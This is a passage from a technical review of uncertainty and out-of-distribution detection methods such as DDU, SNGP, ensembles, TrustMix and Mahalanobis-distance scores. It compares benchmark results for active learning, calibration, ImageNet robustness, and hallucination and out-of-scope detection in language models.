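Active learning is a better test of DDU's separate measures of unfamiliarity and ambiguity, because the method has to choose unfamiliar examples over ambiguous ones. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled MNIST digits and repeatedly added the five with the highest uncertainty, retraining the network each time. The number of labels needed to reach 90% accuracy was as follows.

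| Score used to choose digits | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 245 |
| Ensemble of three, predictive entropy | 185 |
| DDU, feature density | 160 |
| Ensemble of three, mutual information | 155 |

DDU needed about as few labels as the ensemble's mutual information, and a third of the ensemble's training time. On CIFAR-10, where the labeled set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 in steps of 500, DDU again clearly beat softmax entropy and was competitive with the ensemble.

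The division matters most with the Dirty-MNIST pool, where almost all the digits were ambiguous and DDU did far better than softmax entropy. Density from a VGG-16 did significantly worse there than density from the spectrally normalised ResNet-18, so the result also depends on the features.

These results show that the score works in this setting, but they are weaker evidence that it works by measuring density. At 300 labels, each of the ten classes has about 30 images, while the ResNet-18 has 512 features. The class covariance matrices are therefore singular throughout the experiment, and the scores must depend heavily on whatever numerical fix makes them invertible. The pool also contained only digits. If it had included images of shoes, selecting for low density would probably have picked those first, and labelling them would not have helped.

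More recent results from *probly* contradict the idea that epistemic uncertainty is the best guide to which examples to label. The benchmark covers CIFAR-10 and two numerical tables, one describing handwritten letters and the other generated artificially. It measures average test accuracy over all rounds of labelling.

| Method and score | Letters | Artificial data | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, random choice | 93.4% | 87.5% | 79.4% |
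| Ordinary network, smallest margin | 95.9% | 89.0% | 81.5% |
| DDU, density | 94.3% | 69.3% | 81.4% |
| DDU, total or aleatoric uncertainty | 95.6% | 83.9% | 81.9% |
| DUQ | 20.2% | 80.3% | 82.4% |
| SNGP, epistemic uncertainty | 28.6% | 64.9% | 73.9% |
| Ensemble of ten, epistemic uncertainty | 96.0% | 78.3% | 84.3% |

The margin is the difference between the two largest class probabilities, so choosing the smallest margin selects examples near a class boundary. DDU did worse with density than with its other score on all three datasets, by almost 15 points on the artificial data. The comparison with random choice is less direct because the random-choice results came from an ordinary network, so a difference can come from the network as well as from the choice of examples.

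*probly* explains that aleatoric uncertainty is high near class boundaries, where labels are useful. This is compatible with the Dirty-MNIST result. In a curated dataset, the network could often learn to classify a high-entropy input. But in a pool with sixty ambiguous digits for every clean one, almost no high-entropy input can be classified reliably by anyone. The best score therefore depends on how much of the pool is inherently ambiguous.

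The tabular results are also a poor test of the theory behind DDU and SNGP. The tabular networks had two hidden layers and no residual connections, so spectral normalisation gave no lower bound on distances. Even the final 11,000 labels for the letters provide only about 420 examples per class, fewer than the 1,024 features in each layer, so DDU's covariance matrices are again singular. On CIFAR-10, where the network was a ResNet-18, density was only half a point behind.

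### Larger benchmarks

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared 18 methods on ImageNet, all with the same ResNet-50 architecture. No method won at everything:

- For OOD detection, they mixed clean images with mildly corrupted ones. The Mahalanobis distance did best and DDU did worst, with an AUROC of 67.5%.
- For error detection, most methods were within 1.4 points of an ordinary softmax network. Two evidential methods, one of them Posterior Network, did considerably better.
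- For abstention, where the system declines to answer its most uncertain cases, the evidential methods lost their lead because their networks were less accurate.
- For calibration, temperature scaling and a Laplace approximation improved most on the ordinary network, though neither had helped with error detection.

The Mahalanobis distance succeeded, but it was the only method tuned on corrupted images, and the corruptions were of the same kinds and severity as those in the test. Its advantage disappeared at the next level of severity. It also could not separate right from wrong predictions on familiar images.

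Mucsányi and colleagues see this failure as useful, because a score that responds to unfamiliarity and not to ambiguity complements softmax entropy. The Mahalanobis distance was uncorrelated with the disagreement between people who had labelled the same images, and its rank correlation with softmax entropy was only 0.15. By contrast, when they used the entropy decomposition to split the uncertainty of ensembles and similar methods, the two parts had a rank correlation of at least 0.78. The result supports DDU's idea of using two separate scores, even though DDU's own density did badly in the same benchmark.

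They also found that conclusions from CIFAR-10 often do not carry over to ImageNet. On nine of the thirteen tasks, the rank correlation between the methods' order on the two datasets was 0.5 or less. As corruption increased, error detection got worse along with accuracy on CIFAR-10 but stayed almost constant on ImageNet, even when accuracy there fell below 25%. This limits how far one can generalise from the CIFAR results of Postels and colleagues, although their segmentation networks showed a similar weakness in density.

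The difference between the datasets also appears in *probly*. In the table, selective prediction is the accuracy on the cases that remain after rejecting the most uncertain ones, averaged over all rejection rates. The "near" and "far" OOD columns give AUROCs, with near images resembling the training classes more than far ones do.

| Training data | Method | Selective prediction | Near OOD | Far OOD |
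|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary network | 99.3% | 87.2% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | DDU | 99.5% | 89.9% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | DUQ | 99.2% | 85.7% | 90.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | SNGP | 99.1% | 84.7% | 88.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble of ten | 99.7% | 90.1% | 92.8% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary network | 92.7% | 77.7% | 77.9% |
| ImageNet | DDU | 92.8% | 68.1% | 79.8% |
| ImageNet | SNGP | 89.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
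| ImageNet | Ensemble of ten | 93.5% | 78.3% | 82.0% |

On CIFAR-10, DDU matched the ensemble at OOD detection. On ImageNet, it was slightly better than an ordinary network at detecting far OOD images (textures, plants and animals), but almost ten points worse at detecting near OOD images.

Both benchmarks started from pre-trained ImageNet networks and trained them further with each method, so spectral normalisation was applied only after pre-training, which may have weakened its effect. An ImageNet class also has fewer training images than a ResNet-50 has features, so the class's covariance matrix can't be inverted without a numerical fix, and the choice of fix may matter. Neither benchmark tests these explanations.

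DDU's good results in selective prediction are not evidence about density, because *probly* used softmax entropy as DDU's score for this task. They do support the reply on DDU's behalf, since a DDU network can detect doubtful predictions about as well as an ordinary one if the user reads softmax entropy. SNGP did slightly worse than the ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and clearly worse on ImageNet, so its advantage on corrupted images did not reappear. But selective prediction also rewards accuracy, and SNGP could have done worse because its network was less accurate.

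### Using distance to adjust a prediction

Distance can also help with calibration, if a method learns how much to trust the network at each distance. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, do this for networks that are already trained. They mix the network's predictive distribution p_f with a fallback distribution p₀:

p(y | x) = T(x) p_f(y | x) + (1 − T(x)) p₀(y | x)

T(x) = sigmoid(−g(D(x)))

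D is the Mahalanobis distance, and g is a small network whose output never decreases as D grows. Trust in the original prediction therefore never rises with distance, and approaches zero for extremely distant inputs. For classification, the mixing applies to the class scores before the softmax, and the fallback is a Gaussian with the scores' mean and variance on the training data.

TrustMix resembles Yoon and Kim's method, which shrinks the class scores as density falls, but it learns how strongly to react. It can learn this from held-out familiar data alone, because some familiar inputs are further from the training features than others. When Ziomek and colleagues removed the most distant held-out examples, performance under shift usually dropped much more than when they removed the same number at random.

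They measured calibration errors on clean images and on images with the most severe level of corruption. The CIFAR-100 network was a Wide-ResNet-28-10, and the ImageNet network was a transformer.

| Method | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 6.3 points | 28.8 points | 5.8 points | 2.8 points |
| Temperature scaling | 4.1 points | 22.5 points | 3.4 points | 10.1 points |
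| TrustMix | 3.3 points | 19.2 points | 1.8 points | 2.1 points |

On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the difference between TrustMix and temperature scaling is within the variation between runs. The difference is clearer on ImageNet, where temperature scaling improved calibration on clean images but made it much worse on corrupted ones. TrustMix avoided this loss of calibration, but its average log-likelihood on corrupted ImageNet images was slightly worse than with no correction.

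Ziomek and colleagues also checked whether distance predicts failure. Across nine combinations of training and test data, the rank correlation between the Mahalanobis distance and the network's loss ranged from 0.08, for predicting a ship's engine power, to 0.49, for a task with photographs of faces. It was 0.40 for CIFAR-10 and 0.39 for ImageNet. Every correlation was positive and statistically significant, but most are too weak for distance to be a good error detector by itself. The correlations were also calculated on familiar and shifted data together, so some of the association may arise because shifted inputs are more distant and harder.

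A weak signal can still help with calibration, because calibration depends only on how often the network is wrong at a given distance, not on which predictions are wrong. This may be why the Mahalanobis distance is useful in TrustMix even though it failed to separate errors from correct predictions in the ImageNet benchmark.

The method's weakness is that it must give the network's predictions less weight as distance increases, even where they are still right. On ImageNet, the original predictions were better than the fallback at every distance Ziomek and colleagues measured. The mixture was still better than either one alone, so the learned function presumably did not give the fallback too much weight.

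### Does OOD detection rest on the wrong question?

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to using a classifier's uncertainty or features for OOD detection at all. They argue that uncertainty-based methods confuse being uncertain about the label with being OOD, and that feature-based methods confuse being far in feature space with being OOD. They also argue that these confusions cause errors that no improvement within the same approach can remove, including larger models, more data, better estimates of epistemic uncertainty, and combinations of features with class scores.

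The first half of the argument is hard to dispute. An input can be familiar and still have an uncertain label, as the ambiguous 4 does. The coloured 7 is unfamiliar, but a model with good evidence that colour is irrelevant should be certain of its label. Better estimates of epistemic uncertainty would not help with this digit, because there is nothing more to learn about its label.

For feature distance, we can test the claim with a single feature z that follows a standard Gaussian on the training data. The score is the distance |z| from the mean. Suppose the OOD inputs also have a mean of zero but a standard deviation of s. The AUROC is then

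(2/π) arctan(s)

| Spread of OOD features (s) | AUROC of distance | Best possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84% | 84% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1/4 | 16% | 84% |

The error in the middle row is irreducible because feature collapse has given familiar and unfamiliar inputs the same feature distribution. In the last row, the features contain the information needed to distinguish them, and reversing the score removes the error. But the training data are the same in all three rows, so we can't use them to decide whether to reverse the score. The ResNet-18 that gave house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images had the last row's problem in its early layers.

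In general, the best score is the ratio p_out(z)/p_in(z), where p_in is the density of familiar features and p_out is the density of OOD features. A density model fitted to the training data estimates only p_in. Low density is the right criterion if p_out is roughly constant over the region that matters. Otherwise, using it amounts to guessing what the OOD inputs will be like. Even a perfect generative model of the training images would have this limitation. Li and colleagues conclude that generative models have fundamental limitations of their own, so switching to them does not solve the problem.

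The scores can still be right most of the time, even if they measure something slightly different from whether an input is unfamiliar. DDU, for example, separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of almost 98%. The objection is strongest for OOD inputs that resemble the training data, and the near-OOD results on ImageNet, where DDU reached only 68%, are consistent with this. The argument does mean there is no guarantee that a low density always indicates an unfamiliar input, or a high density a familiar one.

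One way to learn about p_out is outlier exposure, which trains the detector on examples of OOD inputs. Li and colleagues count this among the remedies that fail to fix the underlying problem. It can work, but only for outliers like those in the examples. For example, the Mahalanobis distance lost its lead when the severity of the corruption changed by one level.

The objection also applies to OOD detection when the user's aim is to avoid mistakes. Even a perfect OOD detector would reject the coloured 7 and accept the ambiguous 4. For avoiding mistakes, the published results favour starting with the softmax entropy of an accurate network, or with an ensemble if there is enough computing power, and adding density or distance as a signal for inputs whose class probabilities may be meaningless.

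## Feature density in language models

Researchers also apply density and distance scores to language models, to recognise requests outside a system's purpose and to detect hallucinations, which are statements unsupported by the evidence the model should rely on. Current language models are transformers, which have no single feature vector and no training set that is easy to fit a density to. Users therefore have to choose which features to use and which data to fit, and these choices can determine whether a score works at all.

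### From tokens to one vector

A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a vector, called a hidden state, for each token at each layer. For 100 tokens, a 32-layer model produces 3,200 hidden states, but a density model needs one vector per text.

The usual solution is to average one layer's hidden states over the tokens. Averaging over the input shows whether a request is unusual, and averaging over the generated tokens shows whether an answer is. But an average can hide a local mistake. If a wrong date moves one token's hidden state by 10 units in a 200-token answer, the average moves by only 0.05.

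The average hidden state also depends on the text's length, because averaging over more tokens cancels more of the variation between them. If hidden states varied independently, the average for a 100-token answer would typically lie half as far from the centre as the average for a 25-token answer. One can avoid averaging by using only the last token's hidden state, which depends on the whole text. But the model uses this state to predict the next token, so the state may contain little information about earlier text that doesn't affect that prediction.

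*Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG* (2025) uses individual attention heads, which work in parallel within a layer and pass information between tokens. Detection was better with heads than with whole layers. But the method picks the heads that best detect hallucinations in a training set, so it needs examples of hallucinations as well as familiar text.

### A reference set instead of the training data

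For an image classifier, "familiar" means similar to the training images. A language model's equivalent of those images is its pretraining corpus, which is vast and usually unavailable to the model's users.

Even if the full training corpus were available, it would often be the wrong standard for deciding which inputs are out-of-distribution. Liu and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for weather queries, whose users can type requests on any topic. A question about football is out-of-distribution for this chatbot, although the underlying model was probably trained on millions of sentences about the sport.

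Researchers fit the density to a reference set, a sample of texts that represents normal use. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) defines out-of-distribution (OOD) text as text that differs from the deployment reference, rather than text absent from the pretraining data. Low density then means only that a text is unlike the reference texts.

The reference can even be a single prompt. The attention-head method compares the hidden states of an answer's tokens with those of the prompt's tokens, using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of vectors:

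MMD² = mean k(p, p′) + mean k(r, r′) − 2 · mean k(p, r)

Here p and p′ are prompt tokens, r and r′ are answer tokens, and k is a kernel such as the RBF kernel. The distance is large if tokens resemble tokens in their own set more than tokens in the other set. The distance suits systems that retrieve documents and put them in the prompt, because an answer should stay close to those documents.

### Attention and the Lipschitz bound

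Liu and colleagues present SNGP as a method for residual image networks and for transformers, which also have residual connections. Their theorem requires the function g in every residual block to have a limited Lipschitz constant, but attention layers violate this requirement.

An attention layer computes a weighted average of token vectors. Without the learned weight matrices, the output for token i is

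Σ_j softmax_j(x_i · x_j) x_j

If three tokens are each represented by a single number, t, a and −a, then the first token's output changes with t at a rate of (1 + 2a²)/3 when t = 0.

| a | Rate of change |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 67 |
| 100 | 6,667 |

Leaving out the weight matrices is the same as setting each one to 1, so spectral normalisation with a limit of 1 would change nothing here. The rate still grows without bound as a increases, because a small change in t shifts the average between a and −a, and a larger a makes this shift bigger and more sudden. This is why standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, as *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* shows.

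In practice, transformers limit the size of their vectors with layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on vectors of limited size, but that constant isn't guaranteed to be below 1. BERT, an early transformer, also normalises after adding the input x to the output g(x). The lower bound for x + g(x) therefore doesn't apply to the whole block, because layer normalisation maps z and 10z to practically the same vector.

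A trained transformer may still keep unfamiliar texts apart from familiar ones, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### SNGP on BERT

In 2020, Liu and colleagues tested SNGP on BERT using CLINC, a dataset of requests to a conversational assistant. Some requests are out of scope, meaning they match none of the services the assistant offers. SNGP's spectral normalisation limits the weight matrices of the hidden layers, but not the products between token vectors that make attention unbounded.

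They report that SNGP detected out-of-scope requests about as well as a deep ensemble, with the accuracy and speed of a single network. SNGP also matched an ensemble in the later BERT experiments by Zhang and colleagues, with an AUROC of about 97%.

These results are mostly of historical interest, because BERT is much smaller than current models and does not generate answers. They also provide little evidence about the Lipschitz argument, because the theorem does not cover BERT and because DDAR, which relaxes the constraint, did equally well.

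Training on the task probably matters more. BERT had learned from labelled examples to distinguish the assistant's services, so its features suited the problem. Saghir used Qwen3-0.6B, a general-purpose model without such training. Distance to the ten nearest reference texts in its final layer separated in-scope from out-of-scope CLINC requests with an AUROC of only 66.8%. The comparison is rough because Saghir also matched the lengths of the two groups of requests.

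### Distance scores for hallucinations

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 uncertainty scores on three models: Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. These models are small and several years old. The researchers chose them because RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked hallucinations by hand, contains answers from these models. A larger language model judged the answers in the other three tasks:

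- RAGTruth tests whether answers are faithful to documents in the prompt.
- PreciseWikiQA asks short factual questions based on Wikipedia.
- LongWiki asks for long factual answers.
- NonExistentRefusal asks about invented things, so the model should decline to answer.

Their density scores use hidden states averaged over the generated tokens. For each task, they fitted the reference distribution to a separate training set of 1,000 examples from the same task.

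The Mahalanobis distance uses a single Gaussian because there are no classes. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same construction. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a background Gaussian, fitted here to C4, a large collection of web text. An answer scores high if it is unlike the task's examples but close to ordinary web text. Robust density estimation projects the hidden states onto fewer dimensions, then fits a covariance matrix that is less sensitive to outliers.

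Rank fusion combines the distance with perplexity, which is high if the model gave the tokens of its answer low probabilities:

fused score = ½ [F_P(perplexity) + F_D(distance)]

F_P and F_D are the shares of reference examples with a lower perplexity and a smaller distance than the answer, respectively. Using shares puts the two quantities on the same scale, even though their units differ. For example, an answer with a higher perplexity than 80% of the reference examples and a larger distance than 30% of them has a fused score of 0.55.

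The table gives AUROCs for ranking bad answers above good ones, averaged over the three models. Sequence probability is the probability of the whole answer, and low values count as uncertain.

| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 27% | 50% | 40% | 35% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 29% | 48% | 42% | 30% |
| Robust density estimation | 32% | 51% | 49% | 36% |
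| Perplexity | 44% | 64% | 57% | 43% |
| Rank fusion (perplexity and Mahalanobis) | 44% | 64% | 57% | 43% |
| Sequence probability | 64% | 71% | 56% | 67% |
| Number of tokens | 69% | 61% | 49% | 70% |

The Mahalanobis distance and its relative version were each among the five worst scores in ten of the twelve combinations of model and task. Agnimo and colleagues advise against using such scores without first checking them on the dataset in question. They interpret the scores as measures of familiarity, not of confidence in an answer. A hallucinated answer comes from the same model as a correct one, so it need not look unusual.

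### Why the distances did worse than chance

That explanation would account for an AUROC near 50%, but not for 27%, which means that hallucinated answers on RAGTruth were usually closer to the reference than faithful ones. At least two aspects of the design could cause this.

One is the make-up of the reference set. In these tests, the share of bad answers ranged from 57% for Llama-2-13B on RAGTruth to 96% for Llama-2-7B on NonExistentRefusal. If the reference answers contained similar shares of mistakes, an answer close to them would often resemble a typical mistake.

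Suppose each answer has a single feature, drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1 and a mean of 0 for wrong answers and 3 for right ones. The score is the feature's distance from the reference mean.

| Wrong answers in the reference set | Reference mean | AUROC for detecting wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 97% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.3 | 6% |

The features and the type of score are the same in every row, so the whole difference comes from the reference set.

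NonExistentRefusal has a related problem. Its reference set consists of questions about invented things, so such questions are familiar by definition. Flagging them as unfamiliar would require a reference set of questions about real things.

The other possible cause is answer length. On RAGTruth, the share of Llama-2-13B's answers that contained hallucinations rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Since averages over more tokens tend to lie closer to the centre, a distance score would rank these long answers as more familiar.

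The covariance matrix is a third weakness, although it doesn't by itself explain the direction of the error. Hidden states have 4,096 numbers in the two 7B models and 5,120 in Llama-2-13B, so 1,000 examples cannot give an invertible covariance matrix. Any numerical fix then makes new answers look much further away than the reference examples. If almost every new answer is further away than all the reference examples, F_D is 1 for almost all of them and has no effect on the ranking, which may explain why rank fusion scored the same as perplexity alone on every task. Robust density estimation avoids the singular matrix by reducing the dimension, but its AUROC on RAGTruth was still only 32%, so the matrix cannot be the main problem.

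These results are not evidence of feature collapse. The test questions came from the same tasks as the reference sets, so the study tested whether the score detects errors, not whether it detects unfamiliar inputs. Reversing the score would also turn an AUROC of 27% into 73%, which would be impossible if good and bad answers had identical features. The difference in features may reflect only length.

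### Useful features and backward scores

Saghir studied how to detect unusual inputs and controlled for length. The familiar inputs were ordinary texts, and the OOD inputs were toxic messages to a chatbot (ToxicChat), hateful tweets (HateSpeech), attempts to bypass a model's safety rules (Jailbreak), or spam.

One score, adapted from a hallucination detector, separated spam from normal messages with an AUROC of 91.9%. The AUROC fell to 53.0% when the comparison controlled for length by using equal numbers of spam and normal messages within each range of lengths.

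The main experiment used nine features to summarise how Qwen3-0.6B processes a text, such as how much the hidden states change direction from one layer to the next. A text's score was its Mahalanobis distance from a set of 200 to 250 familiar texts, which is enough examples to avoid the covariance problem with nine features. Saghir used labelled examples to choose the nine features from 21 candidates, then tested the score on separate data.

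On this separate data, the distance had an AUROC of 45.7% for ToxicChat and 44.4% for HateSpeech. A linear classifier using the same nine features, but trained on labelled examples, reached 65.6% and 64.4%. The features contained useful information, but the distance tended to rank the texts in the wrong order.

To explain this, Saghir split a group's mean squared distance from the reference mean μ into two parts:

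mean squared distance = (ν − μ)ᵀ P (ν − μ) + tr(PC)

ν is the group's own mean, C is its covariance matrix, and P is the inverse of the reference covariance matrix, with a small constant added before inversion. The first term measures how far the group's centre is from the reference, and the second measures how widely the group spreads around its own centre. The next two columns give the OOD group's value minus the familiar group's value for each term.

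| Task | AUROC | Difference in centre | Difference in spread | AUROC with equal spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 45.7% | +0.7 | −2.4 | 57.2% |
| HateSpeech | 44.4% | +0.4 | −2.1 | 54.5% |
| Jailbreak | 65.7% | +4.1 | −1.1 | 68.5% |
| Spam | 74.2% | +5.1 | +4.3 | 63.6% |

In every task, the centre of the OOD group was further from the reference than the centre of the familiar group. But toxic and hateful texts clustered so tightly that their average distance from the reference was still smaller than that of the familiar texts.

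For the last column, Saghir moved each OOD point directly towards or away from its group's centre until both groups had the same spread. This raised the AUROC for ToxicChat and HateSpeech, which supports the explanation, but lowered it for spam, where the wide spread had been helping. The change requires knowing which texts are OOD, so it can only be used to diagnose the problem.

The evidence for reversal is moderate. The 95% interval for ToxicChat on the separate data runs from 37.4% to 54.0%, which includes chance (50%). The reversal also appeared on two new datasets, with scores of 46.7% for toxic comments and 43.5% for ironic tweets, and both intervals lie below 50%. In ten other evaluations, five scores were clearly above chance and five were inconclusive. All the models had at most 4 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

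Distances detected OOD texts better when those texts differed in topic from the in-distribution texts. Distances to the ten nearest reference texts in the final layer gave an AUROC of 90.4% for detecting sports news among world news, but only 57.3% on Banking77, where both groups consist of customers' questions to a bank.

Saghir concludes that researchers should test the ranking directly rather than assume that informative features lead to good detection. The study does not establish why toxic or ironic texts cluster more tightly.

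### Collapse, score or reference set?

A distance score can fail because the features have collapsed, because the score uses the features badly, or because the reference set represents the wrong thing. A low AUROC alone does not show which.

Training a classifier on the same features with labelled examples tests for collapse. If the classifier separates the two groups, the features have not collapsed completely, but they may still have collapsed for many inputs. For example, the AUROC of 64.4% for HateSpeech is possible even if 71% of the hateful tweets have features distributed like those of ordinary ones. If the classifier fails, the features may have collapsed, but the classifier may also be too simple or have too few examples. On the new dataset of toxic comments, the classifier trained on ToxicChat and HateSpeech reached only 55.5%, with an interval that includes chance, so the cause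 of the backward score there is less certain.

Summarising the hidden states can also lose information. For spam, distances in the final layer scored 89.1%, compared with 74.2% for the nine summary features from the same forward passes. Some of this gap may arise because the two scores measure distance differently. For ToxicChat, the nine features scored higher than the final layer, which reached 30.2%, but both scores were below chance.

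One can test the reference set by changing it while keeping the features and the score fixed. For the hallucination results, one could refit the Gaussian to correct answers only, matched in length to the wrong ones. If the AUROC then rose well above 50%, the problem would be the original reference set. If it stayed low while a classifier on the same hidden states did well, the problem would be the distance score. SAPLMA, which Azaria and Mitchell proposed in 2023, trains such a classifier to predict whether a statement is true. It needs labelled statements, but it does not depend on false statements being unfamiliar.
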